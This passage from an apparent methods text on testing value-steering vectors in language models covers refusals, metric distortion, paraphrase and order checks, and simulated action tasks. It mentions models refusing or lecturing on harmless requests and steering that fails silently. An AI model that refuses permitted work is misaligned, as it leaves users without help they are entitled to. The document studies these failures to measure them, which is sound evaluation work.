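Sometimes the model interprets the vector correctly but has a good reason not to follow it. Suppose a user sets loyalty high and authority low, then asks for help hiding a friend's income from the tax office. The developer may want the model to refuse. If the user asks only how to report the friend, the same vector shouldn't lead to a refusal or a lecture on friendship, because the request is harmless and clear. The developer has to decide in advance which takes priority when the vector, the request and the safety rules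 conflict. A reasonable order is safety rules first, then the explicit request, then the vector for whatever those leave open.

Tests often blur this distinction. Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if the model still refused to rate at least one item in that role after repeated attempts. Mahajan and colleagues left answers of "depends" and "equal" out of their rankings. Both choices have technical reasons, but the missing answers are probably not a random sample. If a model refuses mostly in extreme roles, dropping those roles makes it look less susceptible than it is.

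Suppose a developer tests "authority low" on 100 requests, and the model follows the setting in 45 replies, ignores it in 15 and refuses in 40. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 45%, while leaving them out gives 75%. Averaging a judge's scores can be even more misleading. If the 60 answers average −5 for authority, and the judge gives each refusal +5 because the refusal mentions the law, the overall average is −1. The model then appears to follow the setting weakly, when it actually either answers or refuses. Reporting the three counts separately avoids both problems.

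Two further tests help find the cause of a refusal. If the model also refuses the request without the vector, the request is the problem. If it refuses only with the vector, the developer can try the same vector on a harmless request. If the model answers, this suggests that the combination of vector and original request triggered the refusal. If it refuses again, this suggests that the vector's setting alone triggers refusals.

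Developers can detect misunderstanding by asking the model which option fits the setting, as Huang and colleagues do. If the model identifies the right option but doesn't choose it when told to hold the value, it has understood the setting. It may be refusing, or its trained default may be too strong. If the model says openly that it won't take that position, it is refusing. If it gives its usual advice as though the vector weren't there, the setting has failed, and the user has no way of noticing.

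### Checks a developer can run

To test the effect of paraphrase, the developer writes each vector in at least five ways, including one that names the values and one that describes them, since the difference between those two was large in the political test. The developer then compares the spread across wordings with the effect of the setting. With 100 replies per wording and a share near 50%, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 replies per wording, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

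*Permuted order.* Lekkerkerker shuffled the answer options but kept the profile's layout the same, so the thesis can't show whether a setting counts for more when it comes first. Six settings have 720 possible orders, but six are enough for a basic check. The original order and the five made by repeatedly moving the first setting to the end put each setting in every position once.

A neutral request, such as one for a spreadsheet formula, should get the same formula under every vector. Under the weight reading, the tone shouldn't change either, because no values conflict. Under the target reading, the vector may be meant to change the tone, but the formula should still be correct. To test whether earlier conversation affects the response, an evaluator can also put neutral material before the request, such as a few turns about a holiday or an unrelated good deed.

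In an action task, the developer gives the model a simulated mailbox and a form for reporting tax evasion, and records whether it writes to the friend, files the report or does nothing. Comparing the result with the model's advice under the same vector shows whether the setting carries over from advice to actions. The simulation should also let the model stop and ask the user, because otherwise a cautious model has to choose one of the other options and will seem more decided than it is.

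When a model fails these checks, having a second system audit and rewrite the finished dialogue may be a better first fix than making the model reason about the vector before answering. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, this improved agreement with the stated values more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.
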